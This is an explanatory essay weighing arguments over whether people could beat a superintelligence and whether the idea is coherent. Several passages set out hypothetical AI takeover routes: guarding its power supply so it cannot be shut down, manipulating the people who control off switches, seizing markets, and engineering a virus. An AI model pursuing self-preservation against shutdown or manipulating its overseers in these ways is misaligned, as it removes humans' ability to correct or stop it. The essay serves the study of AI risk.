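# Can Humans Outsmart a Superintelligence, and Is the Idea of One Coherent?

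## What the two claims say

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about such minds since at least the 1960s, usually imagining them as machines. They disagree about what would happen if a superintelligence wanted something that people did not want. Some think people would lose because it would have anticipated whatever they tried. Some think people might well win. Others think the question is meaningless because no such mind could exist.

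Two claims underlie the argument. The *defeat claim* is that people cannot reliably out-reason a far more intelligent agent when their aims conflict. The *contradiction claim* is that no such agent can exist, or at least none with a simpler mind than ours, because the description contradicts itself. If no superintelligence can exist at all, the defeat claim is no cause for fear, because it concerns an impossible opponent. If only the simpler-minded ones are impossible, people might still lose to a complicated one.

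### Agents, goals and intelligence

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a fox or a chess program. Its *goal* is the outcome those actions tend toward, whether or not the agent feels any desire. Two agents have a *conflict of aims* when they cannot both achieve their goals. A *domain* is a bounded kind of task or contest, such as chess, persuasion or engineering.

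Intelligence is the hard one. Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a book chapter on the subject, quotes the definition that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave in a 2008 doctoral dissertation: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The wide range is what separates intelligence from skill. A chess program does superbly in one environment and nothing at all in the others, so by Legg's standard it has very little intelligence, however many grandmasters it beats. (Legg and the mathematician Marcus Hutter also gave the idea a formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks.)

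*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what will happen. Forecasts can be checked against events, so two good forecasters with the same information end up making much the same forecasts. Steering is bringing about one outcome rather than another, and being good at it doesn't determine which outcome someone wants. Two equally skilled generals can want opposite things. A superintelligence could therefore agree with us about every fact and still oppose us.

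### Outsmarting and overpowering

Suppose Dana and Luis want the same bicycle at a garage sale, but neither will pay the eighty dollars the seller is asking. Dana guesses that the seller dreads carrying things back indoors, and she knows that Luis has to collect his daughter at one. She waits until ten to two and gets the bicycle for forty. Dana has outsmarted Luis, because she won by predicting better and choosing better moves. If she had taken the bicycle from him by force, she would have overpowered him. If she had brought six cousins to crowd the driveway, she would have outnumbered him, and if his car had broken down on the way, she would have been lucky. Luis goes home without the bicycle in every case, but only the first is much evidence of who reasons better.

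The categories overlap in practice. Dana may have six cousins on hand because she thought to promise them lunch, in which case her advantage in numbers came from earlier planning. The deciding factor is how the winner got the advantage.

The chess program Stockfish beats any human player whatever the human tries, "short of turning Stockfish off", as Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement. Someone who pulls the plug stops the program but does not outplay it at chess. Yudkowsky gives the reverse case in *Superintelligent*, an online reference entry last updated in 2016. A careful tic-tac-toe player can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat one within the rules of the game. If it wanted badly enough to win, though, it might sabotage the human player.

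Both cases depend on what counts as part of the contest. The defeat claim covers everything either side could do in the world, including reaching the off switch. A person who reaches the switch because the machine didn't anticipate her has outsmarted it, but if it did anticipate her and had no means of stopping her, she has overpowered it. Overpowering it would be very welcome, but it would not be evidence against the defeat claim.

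### How the defeat claim could be false

The defeat claim is easily made true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals and a superintelligence is defined as better than people at everything, including conflict. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that they build their conclusion into their premise by including steering in the meaning of intelligence. Its counterexample is Google Maps, which predicts commute times but cannot drive your car.

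The solution is to measure the ability in science, engineering, languages and games, which researchers can test without any conflict of aims. The defeat claim is then a prediction that a system far ahead of people in these areas would also win by reasoning when its aims conflicted with ours. The prediction could be wrong if skill at engineering did not carry over to deception or negotiation, or if conflicts depended mostly on facts that neither side knows, since extra intelligence would then help little. If people kept winning a decent share of open-ended contests against such a system without relying on force, numbers or luck, the defeat claim would be false.

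Because the claim says "reliably", one human victory in a hundred would not refute it, and neither would a lifetime of drawn games of tic-tac-toe. "Far more intelligent" excludes an agent only slightly more intelligent than its rivals, which would commonly lose to them some of the time. "People" is the vaguest term, since it could mean one person, a government, or everyone alive with all their computers. The claim is much bolder if it means everyone than if it means one person.

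### What counts as a superintelligence

The definitions in use differ on that point. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats as the source of the idea. Good's machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than we can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

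In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than even the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom and social skills". This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects, and are very bad at many things that a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that most people now quote, which is also what the word means without further qualification: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

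*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, sets a much higher bar. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts get only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. Without this limit, people could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, so nothing would count as beyond them. The system must also be this good across virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

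How plausible the defeat claim is depends on which of these definitions is used. Good compared the machine with single individuals, as did Bostrom in 1998. A machine could outthink every individual alive and still lose to a large, well-run organisation, since organisations already do what no member could do alone. There is much less hope of this against a system that meets the DeepMind standard. Tens of thousands of experts would not be enough, so people resisting it would have to rely on even greater numbers, tools newer than 2010, or something other than reasoning.

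None of the definitions makes the machine all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues stress that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees, but warns that a supernova is not infinitely hot either, and a flame-retardant jumpsuit would not protect anyone from one. Refuting the defeat claim therefore requires showing not only that a superintelligence has limits, but that people could exploit them.

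As of December 2026, no AI system meets any of these definitions. Some systems far surpass every human in particular domains, such as chess and Go, and AI has recently produced proofs in research mathematics. In June, Genewein and colleagues judged that the models then available were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a median person across most cognitive tasks.

The United States government now uses "superintelligence" in a broader sense than people in the dispute about outsmarting one do. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gave the old one. Giella (2026) reports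 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would seem to include spam filters. The order also started a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026), though only Congress can adopt one.

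### How the contradiction claim could be false

The contradiction claim is that the idea of superintelligence, or of some varieties of it, contradicts itself. A description can do this without looking strange. "The largest prime number" looks as ordinary as "the tallest building", and it takes a proof to show that no such number exists. This is a strong claim, since one working example would refute it, and so would a full description with no inconsistency. Evidence that such a mind would be very hard to build does not support it.

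The narrower form of the claim is about simpler minds, and "simpler" could mean at least three things. It could mean having simple goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to produce as many paperclips as possible. The "paperclip maximizer" has become the stock example. "Simpler" could also mean having fewer faculties than we do, such as no consciousness or no moral sense, or having simpler machinery, with fewer parts or a shorter program. A mind can be simple in one of these senses but not another. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might run on machinery far more elaborate than a brain. Stockfish is simpler than a person in all three senses and beats every person at chess, so simplicity doesn't prevent superhuman play in one domain. The contradiction claim must therefore be that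 simplicity prevents superhuman performance in virtually all domains.

Writers who call the idea incoherent tend to have a superintelligence with simple goals in mind, and they tend to argue for something weaker than a contradiction. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximizer a logical contradiction, but the thesis Morari sets out to defend is that no physically real intelligence, operating in the real world, could have values independent of its intelligence. That would make the paperclip maximizer impossible in our universe, but not logically contradictory. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an essay on a web forum, also argues for less than its title claims. It argues that a paperclip maximizer could never ask why it was making paperclips, so it would lack doubt and self-reflection, and that it is "very hard to imagine" such a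 thing being generally intelligent, which does not show that one is impossible.

The contradiction claim, like the defeat claim, can be made true by definition. If intelligence includes the habit of questioning one's own goals, then a machine that never questions its goals is not intelligent, but this tells us only what to call the machine, not what it could do to us. One reader made roughly this reply under the forum essay. Bostrom uses the word more narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't require sensible goals. His 1998 wording, which includes "general wisdom", gives the contradiction claim more support, since it would be odd to call a compulsive maker of paperclips wise.

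On the thin meaning, the contradiction claim becomes the testable claim that a mind with simple goals, fewer faculties, or simpler machinery would for that reason predict and steer too badly to surpass people across the board. The essay's author argues this in the comments, predicting that an army of generally intelligent robots would beat an army of narrow specialists because general intelligence brings advantages that nobody foresees.

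There are four positions on the two claims. Those who expect people to lose argue that a far smarter agent would anticipate any plan its opponents could form and use openings they had not noticed. Others reply that intelligence does not decide every contest, and that a weaker mind can compete where the rules limit what intelligence can achieve, or where force, resources or chance matter more. Defenders of the contradiction claim hold that a superintelligence with a simpler mind than ours, especially one with a single crude goal, is a contradiction in terms. A fourth group rejects the comparison behind both claims because they think minds differ in too many ways to be ranked on one scale.

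## Why people would be expected to lose to a far smarter agent

The best-known argument that people would lose is Yudkowsky's. He set it out in the mid-2010s in a series of articles for Arbital, an online reference site, and restated it with Soares for general readers in their 2025 book and its online supplement. The argument begins with a reason to think that nobody could guess how a superintelligence would beat us.

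### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of this. Any writer can say that a character is a genius, but showing what the genius does next is harder because the writer has to think of it first.

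Yudkowsky turned this into a claim about real agents, called Vinge's principle. If you could predict exactly what a more capable agent would do in a domain, you would be at least as capable there yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all of its moves. Neither could the engineers who built it. If they had insisted on a program whose every move they could work out in their heads, it would have played no better than they did.

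The principle rules out only exact and complete prediction. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can guess some of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing when it has just lost a queen. The principle also doesn't apply to games simple enough for people to play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a superintelligence has no better moves than the ones people already know.

The principle is about what you can predict in the time you have. One reader objected under the article that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and predict its moves exactly, so Deep Blue is only faster than we are at chess, not better. That is true given enough time, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to work through one second of its search. Better tools do not remove this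 limit. A government could predict a superintelligence by running an exact copy, but to do that it would need a superintelligence of its own.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In a 2008 post called *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people routinely predict outcomes without being able to predict the steps that lead to them. By the same reasoning, someone could predict that a superintelligence would win without being able to predict its moves. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but you are sure enough of the destination to have bought a plane ticket. Yudkowsky likewise can't tell Kasparov's chess from a lesser grandmaster's, and would guess the same move for either. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about who will win the game.

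*Vingean uncertainty* gives a test of what this kind of belief contains. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If you have no idea, you can give each of the twenty possible opening moves 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your percentages. You are exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as you are of Deep Blue's, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

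The implications of a surprising move also depend on which program makes it. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, your prospects have probably got worse, because Deep Blue rated that move above the one you expected and is a better judge than you are. When RandomBlue makes such a move, your prospects have probably improved, because its random choice was a move you had good reason to think was poor.

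Deep Blue wins because it chooses moves for their effect on the result and evaluates that effect better than its opponent does. Unpredictability can't explain the win, since both programs are unpredictable and only one of them wins, so Vinge's principle alone gives no reason to expect defeat. The evidence for Deep Blue's ability is its record against strong players. No superintelligence has a record, so the belief that one would beat us has to rest on how we expect ability in other areas to carry over.

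Another reader, commenting on the 2008 post, thought Yudkowsky was making too much of the airport example. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, and the same is true of anything that keeps correcting its course toward a target. But a thermostat is not a formidable opponent. If you hold a candle under it, the room will freeze, because the thermostat can't detect that only its own corner is warm. The rest of Yudkowsky's argument can be read as an attempt to show that a superintelligence would have no comparable weakness.

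### Options that people cannot imagine

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable*, relative to you, when you cannot hold all its possible strategies in your mind and so cannot say with any precision what it can and can't do. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that you don't, and you might not recognise its solution as a solution even if you saw it beforehand.

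His example is a householder in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. The householder could understand at once the idea of running cold river water over the walls. An air conditioner works because a fluid takes in heat when it evaporates at low pressure and gives up that heat when a compressor squeezes it back into a liquid. Nobody in the 11th century knew this, so the householder could study a sketch of the machine for a year and still have no reason to think it would cool anything.

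A defence that blocks every attack you can think of protects you only against those attacks. You also can't easily put an upper limit on what a far smarter agent might achieve. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the combined armed forces of the world if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start.

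He offers these as illustrations and does not derive them. Strong uncontainability makes them hard to refute, since a critic who calls them impossible may be like someone in the 10th century trying to set limits on the technology of the 20th. But being unable to rule something out is weak evidence for it, since people in the 10th century could not have ruled out air conditioning, which was later built, or levitating castles, which were not.

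Yudkowsky also points out that an AI could be uncontainable without being more capable than people. It might be less competent overall and still surprise everyone by searching a part of a problem that people find awkward to search. The Arbital entry *Rich domain* mentions a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, was meant to produce a clock circuit. It instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from nearby equipment. The engineers had not thought of that, although they were much cleverer than the algorithm.

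### Relative efficiency

So far the argument has shown that we would not know what was coming. To show that we would lose, Yudkowsky needs the idea of *relative efficiency*. An agent is efficient relative to you in a domain when you cannot identify its mistakes there in advance, though it may make some. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he divides this into two kinds. An agent is *epistemically* efficient if you cannot tell which way its estimates will be wrong. It is *instrumentally* efficient if whatever it does serves its goals at least as well as the best alternative you can think of.

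Share prices are the standard example of the epistemic kind. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves Super Mario. But the people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If the market had overlooked the game, the first hedge fund to notice would have bought shares until the price reflected it. The price may still turn out to be much too high or much too low, but the uncle cannot tell which.

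This holds for most shares most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that Warren Buffett bought into Bank of America during its troubles in 2011 and had gained twelve billion dollars within six years, and that some of their friends profited by foreseeing the effect of the COVID lockdowns. But anyone who could do this across the whole market would very quickly have an absurd amount of money, and nobody does.

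They extend the idea to immensely advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens will get the number wrong, since nobody could count the atoms exactly. But we would be silly to predict that their estimate will be about 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light and easy to overlook. If we can think of that, the aliens can too, and they will already have corrected for it.

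Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is an example of instrumental efficiency. When Carlsen makes a move that looks like a blunder, a sensible amateur looks at the board again to find out what he or she has missed. Carlsen does make mistakes, which the chess engine Stockfish can detect, but he is still efficient relative to the amateur, who without a computer should never expect to find a better move than his.

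A player who is only moderately better than you is not efficient relative to you. They will usually win, but they will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognise. Efficiency requires a gap so wide that a move looking bad to you is little evidence that it is bad.

### Flaws that the machine would also see

People would be expected to lose if a superintelligence outmatched all of us in the world at large as thoroughly as Magnus Carlsen outmatches an amateur at chess. It could probably see any flaw in its plan that you could see. Suppose you intend to cut the power to its computers, which will work only if it leaves the supply unguarded. If you thought of this in five minutes, a far better planner that wants to keep running will have thought of it too, and will have guarded against it before giving you any reason to try.

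Yudkowsky considers a case where someone claims that a paperclip maximizer would follow strategy X, and you notice that strategy Y would produce more paperclips. He argues that the machine probably won't follow X, but it may not follow Y either, because there may be an even better strategy that you haven't thought of. If it does follow X, then either Y had a flaw that you missed or X was better than it looked. This rule is useful for rejecting bad predictions, and it applies to many popular stories about defeating machines, which depend on the machine doing something stupid.

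An AI does not have to be very clever to avoid the mistakes of film villains. The supplement's example is *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate humanity by using rockets to lift a city into the sky and then drop it. Flying humanoid robots guard the city, and the heroes defeat them mostly by punching them. In December 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a superintelligence, whether Ultron could have found a more effective method. It promptly produced a list that included engineering a virus.

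Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should refrain from building such a system rather than build one and hope to find a winning move afterwards. The publisher's summary of their 2025 book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, includes the line "The contest wouldn't even be close."

### Rich domains

Most of the argument's examples come from chess, which also suggests a reply. Yudkowsky himself observes that a novice can't foresee a strong program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. People can fully contain the program outside the game, even though they can't contain it within the game. Perhaps they could keep a superintelligence in the same position by letting it work only on problems where they know everything it can do.

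Yudkowsky answers that hardly any such problems exist. A domain is *rich* relative to us when it has too many possible strategies for us to search for the best ones and our knowledge of its rules does not let us rule out outcomes with certainty. Chess as a set of abstract rules is not rich in this sense. Another Arbital entry, *Logical game*, describes it as a universe containing only a board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. An actual game takes place in a room, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the ways to win one, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging the opponent, moving the pieces when nobody is looking and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The novice is safe from these tactics only because the chess program has no information about the room, whereas a superintelligence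 would, by definition, know about it.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a short list of rules will contain a superintelligence, but it is a weaker argument that intelligence can always find a way. Yudkowsky excludes from the rich domains any problem with an isolated solution and no clues to whether the searcher is getting closer. Guessing a long random password is an example, because every wrong guess is equally wrong, though it may be easier to get the password by persuading or tricking someone who knows it. Physical and mathematical limits also bind any agent.

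Yudkowsky counts human psychology as a rich domain, and it is the most important one to include because every off switch has a person in charge of it. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, reports on four experiments by researchers at Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK's AI Security Institute. The experiments tested how well AI systems could change people's views on policy issues and the amounts they might give to charity. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts. Persuading someone to give more to charity is very different from persuading a suspicious guard to open a door. But these systems are far from superintelligent, and they already outperform experts at persuasion, one of the skills the argument relies on.

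The richness of the world also complicates Yudkowsky's argument. If the world is too complicated for us to search completely, it is presumably too complicated for the machine to search completely, so the machine will have missed things too. The argument needs the world to be so rich that we can't foresee what the machine will do, and the machine to understand it so well that we can't find anything it has overlooked. These can both be true if the gap in intelligence is wide enough, but the first doesn't establish the second.

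### The premise about blind spots

The argument that people would lose depends most on the premise that an agent with a large general lead has no blind spots an opponent could exploit. Vinge's principle and all the claims about uncontainability can be true even if this premise is false. But if it is false, a flaw that a person sees in the machine's plan may be real.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the premise can fail. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* ranks levels of performance relative to people. It notes that an AI in a rich domain may play far better than any human and still have "strange weak spots", making moves that human masters can see are wrong. The article on efficiency says that no instrumentally efficient agents are known outside very limited domains.

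The same ranking gives rough dates for chess. By 2006 computers always won, but human advice could still improve their play until around 2016, though the article marks that later claim as needing a citation. If the dates are about right, then for a decade a strong player could see things that the computer missed and would still have lost to it. This supports the case for human defeat, because it suggests a machine doesn't need full efficiency to win. It can make mistakes that people notice, as long as its opponents make worse ones.

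Yudkowsky argues that large companies are not superintelligences, because their mistakes are often obvious. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had thought for years that it should. But noticing the mistake had not helped those investors, since they had no way to profit by correcting it. To refute the claim that people would lose to a far smarter agent, a flaw would have to be one that the weaker side can trigger on purpose and that makes the stronger side lose the whole contest. Such flaws are rarer, but Go players have found them in programs much stronger than they are.

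A reader of the efficiency article offered a short proof that a superintelligence could have no predictable flaws. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could too, because predicting errors is a thinking task and it is better than people at thinking tasks. It would then correct the error, so its estimates would not contain it.

The proof has two gaps. Bostrom's definition covers only "virtually all" domains, and a superintelligence's ability to predict its own errors might be one of the few exceptions. Even if it is better than us at that too, it could still miss errors that we catch, just as the best proofreader in an office will sometimes miss a typo that an intern spots. One could define a superintelligence as something that never misses what a person would notice, but then a system far ahead of us in science and engineering might not qualify.

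Speed makes the premise more plausible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's essay in the same supplement, estimates that a machine on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if its transistors needed a thousand steps to match a single firing of a brain cell. This is an estimate of what the hardware permits, not a measurement of any AI system. If it is right, a plan that took you an afternoon to make could get more than four years' worth of scrutiny in the same amount of time. That should eliminate most oversights, but not flaws in how the machine represents the problem, just as a faster thermostat would still misread a room's temperature with a candle beside it.

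How much the premise matters also depends on the kind of AI. A critic commenting on *Advanced agent properties* complained that Yudkowsky moves back and forth between extremely powerful agents and intermediate ones that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint seems fair, because the rule that a machine will have seen whatever you saw is convincing for extremely powerful agents but unreliable for intermediate ones. Another comment, under the efficiency article, argues that efficiency is enough to produce many of the dangers people worry about, but that almost none of them require it. A reply grants that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

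Yudkowsky and Soares also have a version of the argument that rests on weaker assumptions. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. They also think a strong lead in only one or two respects might be enough to win, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

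The conquistadors are a mixed example. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic that nobody had planned. The alliances owed something to his diplomacy and a good deal to the allies' own quarrel with the Aztecs. His ships, steel and guns better support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they were the accumulated results of other people's thinking and the Aztecs had no time to catch up. A superintelligence might do that sort of thinking itself, much faster, though it would still need someone to build what it designed.

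## How a weaker mind can still win

Cortés had ships, steel, allies and a plan, and nobody can say how much the plan contributed to his victory. Critics of the defeat claim think the same is true of most conflicts. Intelligence is one advantage among several, so a side with enough of the others can beat a cleverer opponent, even one that makes no mistakes, by overpowering it rather than outsmarting it. In some games the weaker mind doesn't need extra resources, because the rules limit how much cleverness can gain.

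### Positions that nobody could win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses games to argue that a weaker mind can still win in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a person at every kind of problem people work on. One of the best chess players in the world could hope for at most a draw against it. But if the machine had only its king and pawns, Hoel, who is not a practised player, expects that he would win easily by trading pieces and driving the king into a corner.

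His other game is StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. The machine wins an even match, but Hoel thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. It may think 100 times faster than they do, but its game runs at the same speed as theirs, so it can't make up the lost production. Hoel tested neither guess. People have played handicapped chess engines often enough for researchers to measure how large a head start a person needs.

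Hoel argues that better thinking decides a contest only when everything else is equal, as in tournament chess, where both players have the same pieces and the same amount of time. He imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to take over the Earth with whatever it starts with, and without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft match in which the machine starts with a single worker and humanity's bases already cover the map. He argues that no strategy would consistently win Conquer the World.

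The argument is sound for a machine that starts with one worker, but readers of Hoel's essay doubted that a superintelligence would start that way. One noted that the argument depends on the word "consistently", since a few people, such as Genghis Khan and Alexander, did get into a position to conquer the world, though both were born princes. (The same reader thought an AI would have little reason to try, because staying alive is much easier than ruling everyone.) Another reader thought the most likely story involves no conquest. People would hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems made better ones, until doing without them was as hard as doing without electricity. If such a system then turned out to have aims of its own, humans would be the ones starting from a much weaker position.

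### Cats, emus and unreliable people

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used cats to argue that a weaker mind can resist a stronger one. Stephen Hawking could have devoted his career to feline psychology and still not have talked his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski expected the objection that this example was unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replied that a new AI would be worse off, since it would be sitting on a server and would have to talk people into things. He added that Einstein could have tried force, but that would not have been a use of his intelligence, and the cat might have put up a good fight.

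The third example is the Emu War. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus damaging crops. The birds scattered, the guns hit few of them, and the army gave up. Cegłowski concluded that even groups of people with modern weapons can fail against much less intelligent creatures.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a point-by-point reply in 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that, unlike Hawking with his cat, software with an internet connection does not need a body. It can trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and employ people, including someone to put a cat in a carrier. The reply also argues that someone with enough time could train Einstein's cat with rewards. And people are easier to influence than cats, which can't follow Hawking's arguments, because people can read, want money,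 and act on long chains of reasoning.

Cegłowski also suggests that if the gap in intelligence were large enough, a machine might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That may be true, but a person can lure a cat into a carrier with tuna without thinking like a cat, and a machine might likewise be able to manipulate people without thinking like them.

MIRI replies to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The later history of the emus fits this. The 1932 expedition had three men and two guns. When the government offered farmers a bounty instead, they killed more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. Emus are still common in Australia, though, because nobody has wanted to get rid of them badly enough. They are better evidence that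 a weaker side can survive an opponent with little at stake than that it can defeat a determined one.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives a more realistic version of the argument. He argues that a machine without a body has to work through people, which is hard. He calls this difficulty "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution. His example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on his secret services to report how Ukrainians would respond. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, and the spies did the same for their superiors. Nobody dared to contradict Putin when the reports reached him, so he didn't know what to expect in Ukraine, even though he had an army and a state.

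A machine that relied on hired or blackmailed people to carry out its plans would face the same problem, and the data it learned from might also be false. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices, and the large share of internet traffic made up of fake users clicking on fake pages. He thinks the stories of machine takeover are bad stories, in which human selfishness only ever helps the machine, but he doesn't think any of this decisively refutes them.

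Friction slows every planner, however, including the governments trying to stop the machine. The machine could lose a good deal to liars and incompetents and still come out ahead if its opponents lost more. Friction does the most harm to whichever side depends more on other people's cooperation. At first that would be the machine, but later it might not be. Experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded human experts suggest that the machine would not be helpless even while it was the more dependent side.

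### Knowledge, allies and copies

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that other people made and shared, and from the banks, phones and trade that let strangers coordinate.

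If Grace is right, a machine somewhat smarter than any person would not automatically have better technology than people. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, working on it. A machine twice as clever as von Neumann might noticeably speed up one such project, but it would not replace the hundred thousand. To get anything done, it would also need money, allies, legal rights and trust, all of which people could withhold.

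Grace's argument works best against a single machine slightly above the human level. She concedes that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with each other, and those are the very things to which she attributes human success. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power:

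- They can take in and put out information faster, so that a current system reads several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or explore more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory.
- They can move from one computer to another.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- Copies can share experience directly, so what one learns the others need not learn again.

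MIRI's reply to Cegłowski argued that we should think of a server farm as "an Einstein per blade", a blade being one thin computer in a rack, so that a single rack holds several villages of Einsteins. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They also estimate that effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year, though they stress that this rate is uncertain and may not last. Ten more years at that rate would be enough to run ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

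This seriously weakens Hoel's picture of a lone entity against the mass of humanity, but numbers still matter. Copies need chips, electricity and buildings, and at first people would own all of them. Identical copies might also make the same mistakes, so a million of them would be worse at noticing an error than a million independent minds.

People would also have AI tools. Grace points out that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. How much these tools narrow the gap depends on whether they stay nearly as capable as the AI that people are competing with, and whether they keep serving their users' interests.

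### Planning far ahead

Hoel asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, two other researchers connected with AI Impacts, turn this kind of doubt into a more exact argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They explain that a system is *chaotic* when small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. After about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

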